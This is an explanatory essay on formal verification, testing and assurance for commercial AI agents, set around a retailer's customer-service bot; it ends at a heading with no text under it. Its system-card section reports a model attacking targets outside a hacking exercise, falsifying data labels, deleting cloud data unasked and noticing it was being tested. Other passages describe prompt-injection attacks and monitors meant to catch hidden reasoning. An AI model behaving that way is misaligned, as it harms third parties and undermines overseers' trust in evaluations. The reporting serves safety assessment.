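# Formal verification and assurance in commercial AI products

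## What verification and assurance mean for an AI product

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a stated range. Chip makers have used it for decades, and engineers have proved properties of a C compiler, several operating-system kernels and cryptographic code used in the Firefox browser. Makers of commercial AI products (chatbots, coding assistants, agents that answer customers and act on their accounts) seldom use it. They usually rely on tests, monitoring and written reports when they release a product. Some people attribute this to the cost of proofs, others to a market that does not pay for assurance. Both explanations depend on which property a firm would prove, and about which part of its product.

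Suppose an online retailer puts a customer-service agent on its website. The agent is built on a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text. The retailer has connected it to the order database and to tools that issue refunds and change addresses. The retailer's most important requirement is that the agent must never disclose one customer's data to another.

### Specification, verification, validation and assurance

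That requirement is too vague to prove. Verifying a system requires a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues describe the usual form as a set of preconditions on the input and a set of postconditions on the output. For the retailer, the precondition might be that a customer has logged in and typed any message of up to 2,000 characters. The postcondition might be that the reply contains no name, address, order or payment detail from someone else's record.

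Even this wording fails in ordinary cases. A reply that greets one John Smith contains the name of every other John Smith on file, so a harmless answer breaks the rule. It is also unclear whether the agent discloses anything if a stranger types in an email address and it replies that an account already exists under that address. Somebody has to decide, and open-ended language keeps producing such cases.

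Verification checks the system against its specification, while validation checks that both the system and the specification meet the real need. An agent that replies "I can't help with that" to every message satisfies the retailer's specification, so verification will find no fault with it. Validation would find the fault, and it might also show that the rule shuts out a daughter who manages her father's account with his permission.

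Not everyone uses the words this way. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US government's standards institute, treats verification as any check, by any method, that a system meets the requirements it was built to satisfy. A vendor who calls a product "verified" may therefore mean only that it passed some tests. The definitions are still changing. In August 2026, NIST was asking for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, with the public draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

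Assurance is the broadest of these terms. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that names a property and sets limits on its value, on the uncertainty, and on how long and under what conditions the claim applies. An example is "From January to March, with this version of the model and these database permissions, fewer than one conversation in 100,000 will disclose another customer's data". "Our agent protects your privacy" does not qualify because it sets no such limits. The evidence for a claim can include tests, inspections, simulations, audits and proofs. A proof is very strong evidence, but only for the exact claim it proves.

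### Four claims that 10,000 clean tests might support

Suppose the retailer's engineers hold 10,000 test conversations with the agent, many of them attempts to make it reveal other people's orders, and find no case in which it does. What has the retailer learned?

When a company says its AI product does not disclose customers' private information, it is claiming at least that its engineers saw no such disclosure. To support that claim, they need the transcripts and a reliable way to recognise disclosures. Recognising them is difficult because a program that scans replies for card numbers will miss a reply that paraphrases another customer's complaint about a late sofa.

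The retailer might make the stronger claim that the agent passed its test suite. To support this, it needs more evidence: test cases and a pass mark fixed before the run, a record showing that the engineers ran every case, and the exact version of the product they tested. NIST uses the word "testing" only for procedures that are strictly specified and repeatable in this way. The claim still covers only conversations that have already taken place.

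The retailer's managers want to hear that failures will be rare in use, which is a claim about the future. Test results support it only if the test conversations resemble the ones customers will actually have, in roughly the right proportions, and if the product and its users then stay much the same. Attackers break the first condition because they search for a message that works instead of picking messages at random. The second can fail too. A draft specification from ISO/IEC (2025) warns that the environment around an AI system can drift until the inputs no longer match the training data, and that software updates can change the system itself. The number of tests also matters. An agent that leaks in one conversation in 10,000 would show no leaks in 10,000 randomly drawn conversations more than a third of the time.

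The word "never" in the retailer's requirement means that failure must be impossible. Tests could establish this only by covering every possible input. With an alphabet of just 50 characters, the number of possible 2,000-character messages has roughly 3,400 digits. Meeting the requirement therefore takes either a proof that covers every permitted input or a design that gives the agent no access to the data.

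### How a proof covers every input

A toy case shows how a proof can cover so much. Suppose the decision to withhold a record depended on a score computed from two numbers, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1:

*s* = 3*x* − 2*y* + 4

The program withholds the record whenever *s* is positive. An engineer who tests *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.5 gets *s* = 4.5, which passes, but the test covers only that pair of values. Within the range, *s* is smallest when *x* is as small as possible and *y* is as large as possible. At that point, *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, *s* equals 2, so this one calculation proves that *s* is at least 2 for all of the infinitely many pairs in the range. The guarantee doesn't apply outside the range. For example, at *x* = 0 and *y* = 3, *s* is −2 and the program releases the record.

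A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network has a given property for every input in a region. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the region *D* as all inputs within a distance ε of a chosen input *x*\*. The network's computation *f* is arranged so that a result of zero or more means the property holds. The verifier must then prove that *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x* in *D*.

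A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it can confirm every true property. Either one is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete.

Many practical verifiers are sound and incomplete because they work with rough bounds. For example, the expression *x* − *x* + 0.5 always equals 0.5. A program that bounds each term separately, with *x* between 0 and 1, calculates that *x* − *x* could be as low as −1 and the total as low as −0.5. It cannot confirm that the total is positive, though it is. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, such methods raise false alarms but miss no violations, and they can handle larger networks than exact methods can.

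As Szász and colleagues point out, testing that returns "true" whenever it finds no failures is complete but unsound, provided it runs on the product as deployed. If the retailer's agent can never disclose another customer's data, it will pass 10,000 tests, assuming the checker raises no false alarms, but many agents that can disclose such data will pass them too.

### The four layers of an AI product

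The toy score had a formula that anyone could read. The retailer's agent does not, because a trained network differs from ordinary software. In ordinary software, a programmer can protect customers' records with a line of code that checks whether the person logged in owns the record. A reviewer can read that line, and a proof can start from it. Nobody writes such a line for a network. Its developer starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training program changes them over many examples until the outputs look right. Whatever rule the network then follows about other people's data is spread across those numbers, and the developer did not choose it and cannot look it up. Size makes verification harder still. The networks in the main competition for verifiers have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, according to Dolcetti and colleagues, while large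 language models can have hundreds of billions. NIST wrote in 2025 that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable".

The network is also only the innermost of the product's four layers. The second is the software that runs the network, including the servers, compilers and number formats that turn parameters into replies. The third is the application, meaning the permissions, databases and tools that the retailer has connected. The fourth is how people use the product. *AI Safety* (2026) uses two categories instead, failures in how a model pursues a goal and failures in the software, permissions and oversight through which it acts. Four layers are more useful here because a guarantee can fail at each boundary between them.

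A verifier normally models a neural network as a mathematical function with exact arithmetic. The computers that run the network round their numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions and the precision of the number format. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier that is sound for the mathematical network can be unsound for the deployed one.

Commercial products have had more ordinary versions of this gap. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem solely to infrastructure bugs. One bug sent requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. A third, in a compiler,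 surfaced after engineers tried to fix a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic that had sometimes excluded the most likely next word from consideration. Anthropic's evaluations (tests of how a model behaves on chosen tasks) "simply didn't capture the degradation", and a theorem about the model's parameters would not have captured it either.

The failure the retailer fears has already happened elsewhere, at the next boundary, between the running model and the application. On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. The language model played no part in the fault, which OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces to an open-source library that fetched user information from a cache. The library kept a pool of shared connections. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before the answer came back, the answer stayed in the connection,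 and the next person to use that connection could receive it. A change to the server that morning caused a spike in cancellations. OpenAI found that the bug may also have exposed to other users the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers.

Customer-service bots have failed in the same layer. In early 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found databases from the bots of Sears Home Services, an American appliance-repair firm, with no passwords or encryption. They held nearly 3.7 million records, according to SC Media, including about 1.4 million call recordings and more than 54,000 complete chat logs. In Black Hills Information Security's *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler attributes the exposure to a basic security failure, not a sophisticated attack.

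A hole in the application can also undo a guarantee about the model's own behaviour. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes how an autonomous hacking agent from CodeWall got into the database behind Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant, in under two hours. The database held 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that steer the model, and the intruder could have rewritten them. Any assurance McKinsey had about how Lilli answered under the original instructions would then have lapsed, with every parameter still in place. (McKinsey reported no evidence that client data had gone any further than the researchers' test.)

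The application can also work in the retailer's favour. Researchers at Pen Test Partners found that the chatbot of the rail company Eurostar checked only the latest messages in a conversation, so an attacker could slip instructions into older ones. But Eurostar had not connected the bot to its customer database, and TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports no direct risk of a leak. This protection required no proof about the network. The retailer's agent does need order records, so the nearest equivalent is a permission check, in ordinary code, that gives the network only the logged-in customer's records, so that it has no others to repeat. This is probably the most promising way to achieve "never" for a product like this one, though the retailer would still have to close every other path by which data might travel, such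 as a faulty cache.

Verification also doesn't cover what people do. If a thief logs in with a stolen password, the permission check works as specified and the agent gives the thief the victim's address. An employee who pastes one customer's file into another's conversation also bypasses the check. NIST notes more generally that a system that appears to work well in one evaluation may not do so in deployment, where people and organisations interact with it differently.

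Verifying each of the retailer's agents separately does not, in general, establish that the whole system is safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden outcome alone, can reach it together. For example, one of the retailer's agents might be able to read every customer's record but send nothing outside the firm, while another can email anyone but read no records. Each passes inspection on its own, but connecting them makes it possible to disclose customer records. The paper's counterexample is deliberately tiny and does not rule out proofs about whole systems, but it does mean that the connections need their own proof, as Dolcetti and colleagues also argue. Safety engineers reached a similar view long before language models; *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites Nancy Leveson's principle that safety is a property of the whole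 system and never of a single component.

A guarantee about one layer therefore holds on the condition that the inputs stay in the stated range, the machine computes what the proof assumed, and nobody rewrites the instructions. Whoever builds the next layer has to make those conditions true. Suppliers of parts for cars, railways and industrial plant state in writing the assumptions of use under which their safety claims hold, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that AI developers do the same for customers who build on their models. It reports that these customers currently have to construct their own safety arguments for the controls around the model. The retailer has little insight into the network, and the network's developer has little insight into the retailer's customers and database.

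## What evidence commercial AI products ship with

The retailer can't inspect the network it rents, so it must judge its agent by what the suppliers publish and what its own staff can check. Developers of the largest models publish a great deal of evidence, but the firms that build agents from those models publish much less. The businesses that use the agents rely heavily on people reading the output. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests, reviews and audits.

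### What a system card contains

Model developers publish most of their evidence in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on September 3.

Much of the evidence that ships with commercial AI products comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some use difficult conversations from real use, while others test medical advice or hacking skill. An accurate benchmark score can still be misleading. ExploitBench asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI thinks this score may be too high because Astra's training data may have included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on flaws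 that became public after its training data ended.

Other results come from red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. An important attack is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. Gray Swan, an outside security firm, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retrying explains only part of the difference between OpenAI's result and Gray Swan's, because a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would compound to about 3% over 15 independent attempts. Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder as well.

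The test most relevant to the retailer's worry used simulated office software, where OpenAI set up ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions to provoke mistakes. Under the default policy on when to ask the user for approval, Astra's rate of data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) was 4.5%, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary use should produce fewer leaks than a test designed to cause them, but a retailer that needs a guarantee that data will never leak cannot rely on this model's behaviour alone.

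OpenAI also tried to forecast how Astra would behave when its own staff used it. It took 54,218 past tasks that staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, cut each conversation off before the final turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending. Another language model simulated the tool responses. An automated monitor graded each ending from 0 to 4 for misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, which covers actions such as deleting cloud data without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge model tried to pick the real ending, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. However, in 9.6% of the runs Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

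Five outside organisations contributed results, some of them unflattering. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

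Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do. Zero failures in 20,000 runs puts the true rate below about 0.015%, with 95% confidence, if the runs are independent and Astra behaves the same way outside the test. The second condition is doubtful because, at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% and 51% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction.

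Apollo also had only three days. At least one outside tester of the earlier GPT-5 had two to three weeks of continuous access, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Even so, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's rating of AI companies, counts external testing among OpenAI's strengths. Many other developers therefore probably have less external testing to report.

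### Whether the card proves anything

OpenAI offers no formal proof for its claims about Astra's alignment, monitoring or capabilities. Some of the claims are still beyond dispute, and these tend to be the alarming ones. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack, almost entirely without human help. It took 29 hours to break a build that lacked some protections and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. One working attack is enough to establish this capability, but Astra could still attack a system without permission after any number of clean runs. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caveat that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

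The same problem affects claims about what a model cannot do. OpenAI argues that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In one of the experiments it cites, Astra had to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while doing a coding job, and a monitor that could see everything caught it every time. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, lists this among several claims in the card that seem unjustified. The criticism seems fair to me if the claim is that Astra cannot do this at all, since the experiment covers only certain tasks and monitors. The result still makes it less likely that Astra has the ability.

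OpenAI's full argument for release is not public. An internal Safeguards Report informed the decision, and the card gives a summary that leaves out details useful to attackers. This is probably the nearest thing here to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. (Anthropic publishes a comparable risk report, which the outside evaluator METR has reviewed.)

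A buyer has to check which version of a product the evidence describes. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) covers one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have different levels of safeguards. OpenAI ran many of its tests on Astra without the commercial product's filters and monitors. Those results may understate the product's safety, and they don't measure how well the filters work.

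### What the makers of agents publish

Far less evidence is available for agents, which companies build by adding tools and permissions to a model and then sell. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then kept those that could pursue a goal with little supervision, make at least three tool calls in doing so, change things in their environment and handle general tasks. Each product also had to be open to the public, usable without programming and prominent by some measure, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

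The final list has 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms that businesses use to build their own agents. It excludes single-purpose products, so the retailer's customer-service agent would not qualify, though the platform it runs on might.

Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues studied, only four have their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. They could document outside tests for only three, Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. A card for the underlying model doesn't cover the agent's tools, memory or permissions, and the researchers warn that buyers and regulators who rely on such cards may get false assurance.

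The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists the eight safety fields in the Index's broadest count: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed environment), risk evaluations, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. Of the 240 entries for 30 agents, 135 have no public information. The share without public information is 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants.

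The total of 135 blanks probably slightly overstates how much information is missing, since a blank under "known incidents" may mean only that nothing has gone wrong. Eight agents had recorded incidents or security concerns, so this could explain up to 22 of the blanks. Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight fields, is among the agents with recorded incidents or concerns.

Business platforms do publish evidence about security and compliance. Most of the indexed products cite standards such as SOC 2, under which an auditor examines a company's controls over its systems and data. These audits matter to the retailer because many leaks from ordinary chatbots came from unprotected databases, but they don't show whether an agent will give one customer's address to another. HubSpot, which sells Breeze, a platform for building business agents, has compliance certifications and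 has had an outside firm try to break in, but it doesn't publish the test's method or results.

### How businesses check the agents they run

The retailer's own engineers must do the remaining checks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how such teams work by interviewing 20 teams and surveying 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 described systems in production or pilot use.

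Only 31 of the 86 respondents answered the question about checking methods. Of these, 74% used human review, 52% used another language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules, such as a syntax check. The paper's abstract says the 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick every method they used, so the figure only shows how many use human review at all. With 31 answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86% even if the sample were random, and the researchers recruited many respondents through events and their own professional networks.

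Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark for their agent. They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live product, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Every team that used a model to judge answers also had people review some of them. The model scored its confidence in each answer, and experts reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

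How much a team can automate depends on how soon a mistake shows up. A team can quickly check whether a coding agent's program compiles and passes its tests, but an insurance agent's error may surface only much later, as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. The retailer has a similar problem, because a customer whose address went to a stranger may never find out.

Many teams make up for weak checking by restricting the agent. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, and three kept them in sandboxes or simulated environments. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the user, which is close to the permission check that would protect the retailer's customers. The team found this hard to get right because the agent could bypass the settings when tools and documents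 had conflicting permissions.

### What the gaps in the record show

A lack of published results is weak evidence that a firm did no testing. If half of all agent makers ran serious safety tests and 40% of those published the results, a maker that published nothing would still have a 37.5% chance of having tested. If 90% of testers published, that chance would drop to about 9%. Nobody knows the real proportion, but HubSpot's unpublished break-in test and OpenAI's internal report suggest that a lot of work stays private. Pan and colleagues could describe their 20 teams only by keeping them anonymous. Staufer and colleagues used public sources, ran no tests themselves, and recorded "none found" separately from "none". They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

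Unpublished work gives a retailer little basis for confidence, because the retailer has never seen the results. Some vendors may share reports privately with large clients, but a small shop has less leverage to request them.

A company's silence about proofs is harder to interpret than its silence about tests. A company that had proved something important about its agent would have good reason to advertise it, so silence should be stronger evidence that no proof exists than that no tests were run. But a product may contain verified parts that its maker never mentions, such as cryptographic code of the kind used in Firefox. Neither study can show whether unreported proofs exist, because the Index has no safety field for formal proof and the survey did not offer it as an answer.

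Some products come with a mathematical guarantee about one part. ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 that signs its web requests cryptographically, so any website can use a published key to confirm where a request came from. This works for every request unless someone has stolen the private key or broken the cryptography, but it doesn't formally verify the agent or show whether a request is sensible. Amazon sells a tool that uses formal logic to check a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. Both guarantees cover only a narrow property that can be stated exactly, so the network's general behaviour still has to be tested.

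In the table below, "not counted" means the Index's safety fields or the survey's list of methods did not include the item, so its frequency is unknown.

| Product type | Tests | Outside review | Safety case | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model (GPT-6 Astra) | Benchmarks, red teaming, simulated deployment | Results from five organisations | Internal safeguards report, with a public summary | None offered for alignment, monitoring or capability claims |
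| Chat assistants with tools (12) | 44% of safety entries blank | Documented for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex | Not counted | Not counted; ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests |
| Browser and device agents (5) | 60% of safety entries blank | None found for Perplexity's Comet | Not counted | Not counted |
| Platforms for building business agents (13) | 66% of safety entries blank | Mostly security and compliance audits | Not counted | Not counted; Amazon sells a logic-based check on answers |
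| Agents that businesses run (31 survey answers) | Human review 74%, model as judge 52%, fixed rules 42% | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

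## The view that proofs cost firms more than they return

Firms that sell AI products without proofs may have good business reasons. Mike Dodds, a scientist at the American research company Galois, spent years on sales calls with firms that were interested in formal verification. Most of those calls produced no project, because he could not find one that would help the client enough. In *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, which began as part of a talk in late 2024, Dodds argues that engineers who turn down proofs are mostly being rational.

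Dodds argues that a verification project must at least break even. Its benefits, such as security, sales and peace of mind, have to justify the money, staff time and delay involved, and the project must be worth more to the client than anything else the same budget could buy. The best-known verified programs never had to pass this test because research funders paid for them. Dodds was writing about ordinary software, which is usually easier to specify than a chatbot's behaviour, so his argument should apply at least as strongly to the retailer's language model.

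### Why the return comes late

Testing brings benefits early, since an engineer who writes a few tests will probably find a few bugs. Further spending brings less as the remaining bugs get rarer, and no amount of testing gives certainty. A proof brings little benefit while engineers write definitions and prove lemmas (smaller results that the main proof needs). Most of the benefit comes only when they prove the main theorem, so a client who runs out of money halfway gets almost nothing.

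Clients would ask Dodds what they could get for a certain number of months and dollars, and often that budget would cover only a few definitions. If he suggested four times as long and eight times the money, most didn't call back. He couldn't be sure of the larger estimate either. For example, Galois proved two versions of its main theorems about AWS LibCrypto, the cryptographic library of Amazon's cloud business, one for fixed key sizes and one for keys of any size. Although the two looked very similar, the second took nearly as much work as the first.

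Cheaper methods also prevent much of the loss that a proof could prevent. In an invented example, bugs cost a firm $200,000 a year, and each $20,000 it spends on testing and code review halves that loss. After four rounds, the firm has spent $80,000 and still loses $12,500 a year. A $400,000 proof that removed every remaining bug would then take 32 years to pay for itself. Without any tests, the same proof would pay for itself in two years, but the firm would still do better to start with the tests. Hillel Wayne, who specialises in formal specification, makes a similar argument in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* He thinks that going from 90% to 99% correct is much easier than going from 99% to 100%, and that full verification of code is a waste of money for most of the industry.

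Dodds uses the term "gold plating" for proving things only after exhausting the cheaper methods. Galois's work on LibCrypto is an example, since experts had already analysed and audited the code for years. Very few organisations have components critical enough and budgets large enough to justify this. Dodds doubts that replacing tests with a proof would save money in most cases, because code review has benefits besides catching bugs and certification rules often demand particular kinds of test.

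### Buyers who have priced in their bugs

Dodds also writes that "no one cares about correctness", which he admits is an exaggeration. Developers work hard to fix bugs, but many expect some bugs and security flaws to remain, have already allowed for the cost, and would pay almost nothing to have fewer.

One of his colleagues encountered this attitude even in a leader at a manufacturer of high-assurance systems. The manufacturer had no interest in making its product more correct, because it believed the product was already more reliable than its competitors', and reliability did not win or lose it any sales. It wanted relief from compliance testing. Its engineers had to write millions of tests themselves, which slowed releases and made the work hard to staff, but the firm could not sell the product without the tests.

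A proof that replaced those tests might be worth a great deal to this manufacturer, but it can't decide alone to replace them. Chapman, Petcher and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Cryptographic Software at AWS*, hope that proofs will make certification faster, but this will happen only if regulators and test labs agree to give credit for them. If they don't, the firm pays for both the proof and the tests.

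The retailer might make the same calculation about its customer-service agent. If shoppers don't choose a shop for how well it protects their addresses, a proof brings in no sales, and the retailer's calculation leaves out any harm a leak does to customers.

### What a client can learn from a theorem

Even a willing client has trouble knowing what it has bought. The product may be a theorem a thousand lines long in a formal language, and its exact meaning matters. Dodds has not read in detail the formal model behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, and he guesses that most of its users haven't either. They rely on the shorthand that someone has verified it. The client may still find a bug months later, because the proof didn't cover that part of the program, the specification allowed the behaviour, or the client changed something the proof depended on.

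For LibCrypto, Galois dealt with this by agreeing a list of caveats with the client. Dodds says there were 30 or 40. The list AWS published has 25, and separately names 18 functions that the compiler must treat specially for the proofs to work. Some caveats are easy to follow, such as the assumption that the functions for allocating and freeing memory behave correctly. Others take a cryptographer to understand. For example, AES-GCM, a method that encrypts a message and detects tampering, can also protect "additional data" that travels unencrypted, but the proofs don't cover that feature, and they cover the main encryption step only when the data's length is a multiple of 16 bytes.

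Technical caveats tend to get lost as people in a company pass results along. Galois gives the client's engineers technical results with caveats. The engineers simplify both for the chief technology officer, who remembers the results but not the caveats, and the publicity team announces that the system has no bugs. Nobody has lied, but the client now believes something false and will be angry when a bug turns up.

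Verified software can still have bugs. The HACL\* library supplies Firefox with verified cryptographic code. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that in nine years of use, the library's developers twice found bugs in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in small pieces of C code outside the proof. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of Cryspen, described a worse case in one of Cryspen's own libraries. A status file listed part of the code for ML-KEM, a new encryption standard, as verified, but the developers had set the proof tool to accept that part without checking it. The specification also computed a different function from the official standard. A buyer would have had to read the build files to discover this.

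### What hand-made proofs have cost

The seL4 kernel is the usual example of how much work formal verification takes. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Its developers, the Australian research group Trustworthy Systems, completed the first proof of its correctness in 2009. According to the group's summary, *Proof Statistics*, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long. The whole project took about 25 person-years.

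Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team estimated that proving a similar kernel would take six person-years. That is still about three times the effort of writing the kernel, and it assumes a team that already knows how to do such a proof.

Changing verified code requires more proof work. When the team added a small, self-contained feature, repairing the proof took less than a person-week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and verifying the code again took about a person-year. That delay may be acceptable for a research kernel, but probably not for a product with frequent releases. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) describes how Galois runs its proofs automatically on every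 change to a client's code. The proofs generally have to finish in under an hour, and if one blocks a release for no good reason, the client is likely to switch it off.

Other projects were expensive too. Galois's experienced engineers needed about nine person-months to verify two algorithms in LibCrypto. Microsoft's IronFleet project produced 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, which Wayne calculates as four lines a day.

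These prices can still look low compared with the cost of certification. Trustworthy Systems gives a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for certification at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, or about $8.7 million for seL4. (The team originally printed $10,000 a line, which would bring the total to $87 million.) If a person-year costs $200,000, the entire seL4 project cost about $5 million. The comparison is relevant to a firm only if the certifier would accept the proof instead of the usual evidence, a condition Chapman and colleagues set.

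All these figures predate AI-written proofs, which may have changed them a great deal. In 2024, Dodds predicted that AI would make many more kinds of proof worth buying.

### When firms did pay

Intel started using formal verification because of an expensive error in its Pentium chip. In 1994 users learned that the chip gave wrong answers to some divisions. The chip divided using a lookup table, and Intel blamed a faulty script that had left out five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) finds that 16 entries were missing because of a mathematical mistake in the table's definition, and that five of them caused the wrong answers. Intel first called the problem extremely minor, but after weeks of mockery it agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips, which cost it $475 million.

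Two Intel engineers, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), date the company's focus on verifying arithmetic to that bug. Intel first used formal verification on a large scale for the Pentium 4, launched in 2000. It found more than 100 of the 7,855 logic bugs that engineers recorded before sending the design for manufacture. The engineers thought every other check at that stage would have missed about 20 of the 100. One was a multiplication error that random inputs would trigger about once in 500 million trillion attempts, so it might well have reached customers.

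Intel later went further and made proof the main check on the part of the chip that carries out calculations, as Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*. Some instructions take two 80-bit numbers, so they have 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. The work took about 20 person-years, and its cost was competitive with testing. Three bugs still reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than from any other part of the design. One was missed because the specification was incomplete, and another was in logic the team had not yet verified.

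At $200,000 a person-year, that effort cost about $4 million. It would have paid for itself by lowering the chance of another $475 million recall by one percentage point, even if it had saved nothing on testing. Most software firms can't make this argument because they can send out a fix overnight.

Amazon's reasons were different. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes how an engineer spent a couple of weeks writing a precise model of parts of DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. A program called a model checker then explored the possible sequences of events in the model and found a bug that could lose data. The shortest sequence that triggered the bug had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and long testing had all missed it. The model checker tested the design and proved nothing about the code, but the work was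 cheap and avoided the late return that puts off Dodds's clients.

Amazon also pays for full proofs where it thinks a failure would be serious enough. Brooker and Desai give the example of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may see or change what, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*. The team proved security properties of one version of Cedar, then tested the faster version used by customers against the proved one. The retailer could write its permission check in Cedar and benefit from a proof Amazon has already paid for, though it would still have to get its own rules right.

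Some of Amazon's proofs save money directly. Its engineers sped up RSA, a common encryption method, by up to 94% on one of its processors and proved that the faster code was still correct. Cryptography takes up a large share of cloud computing time, so the saving could be considerable. Even a client who puts no value on correctness may want a proof that makes a risky optimisation safe.

Meta's tool Infer searches millions of lines of code for a few kinds of bug, such as errors in handling memory, and engineers with no training in proof can use it. It misses some bugs and raises some false alarms, so a clean result gives weaker assurance than a proof. Its success depended on when engineers saw the reports. Joey Dodds, in *Logic in Industry*, quotes Facebook's finding that engineers fixed 70% of the reported bugs when the tool raised them during code review, and none when they received a separate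 list.

These firms all chose narrow problems. In *Proofs in the Wild*, Dodds (2024) finds that successful projects restrict the property, keep the system small or use huge amounts of labour, and that the big successes had precise, stable and agreed specifications. It also helped that the benefits showed up in the firms' own accounts, as avoided recalls, cheaper computing or saved engineering time. All three firms could spread the cost over an enormous number of chips, requests or lines of code. The permission check is the part of the retailer's product that best fits this pattern.

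### Whether engineers are simply put off

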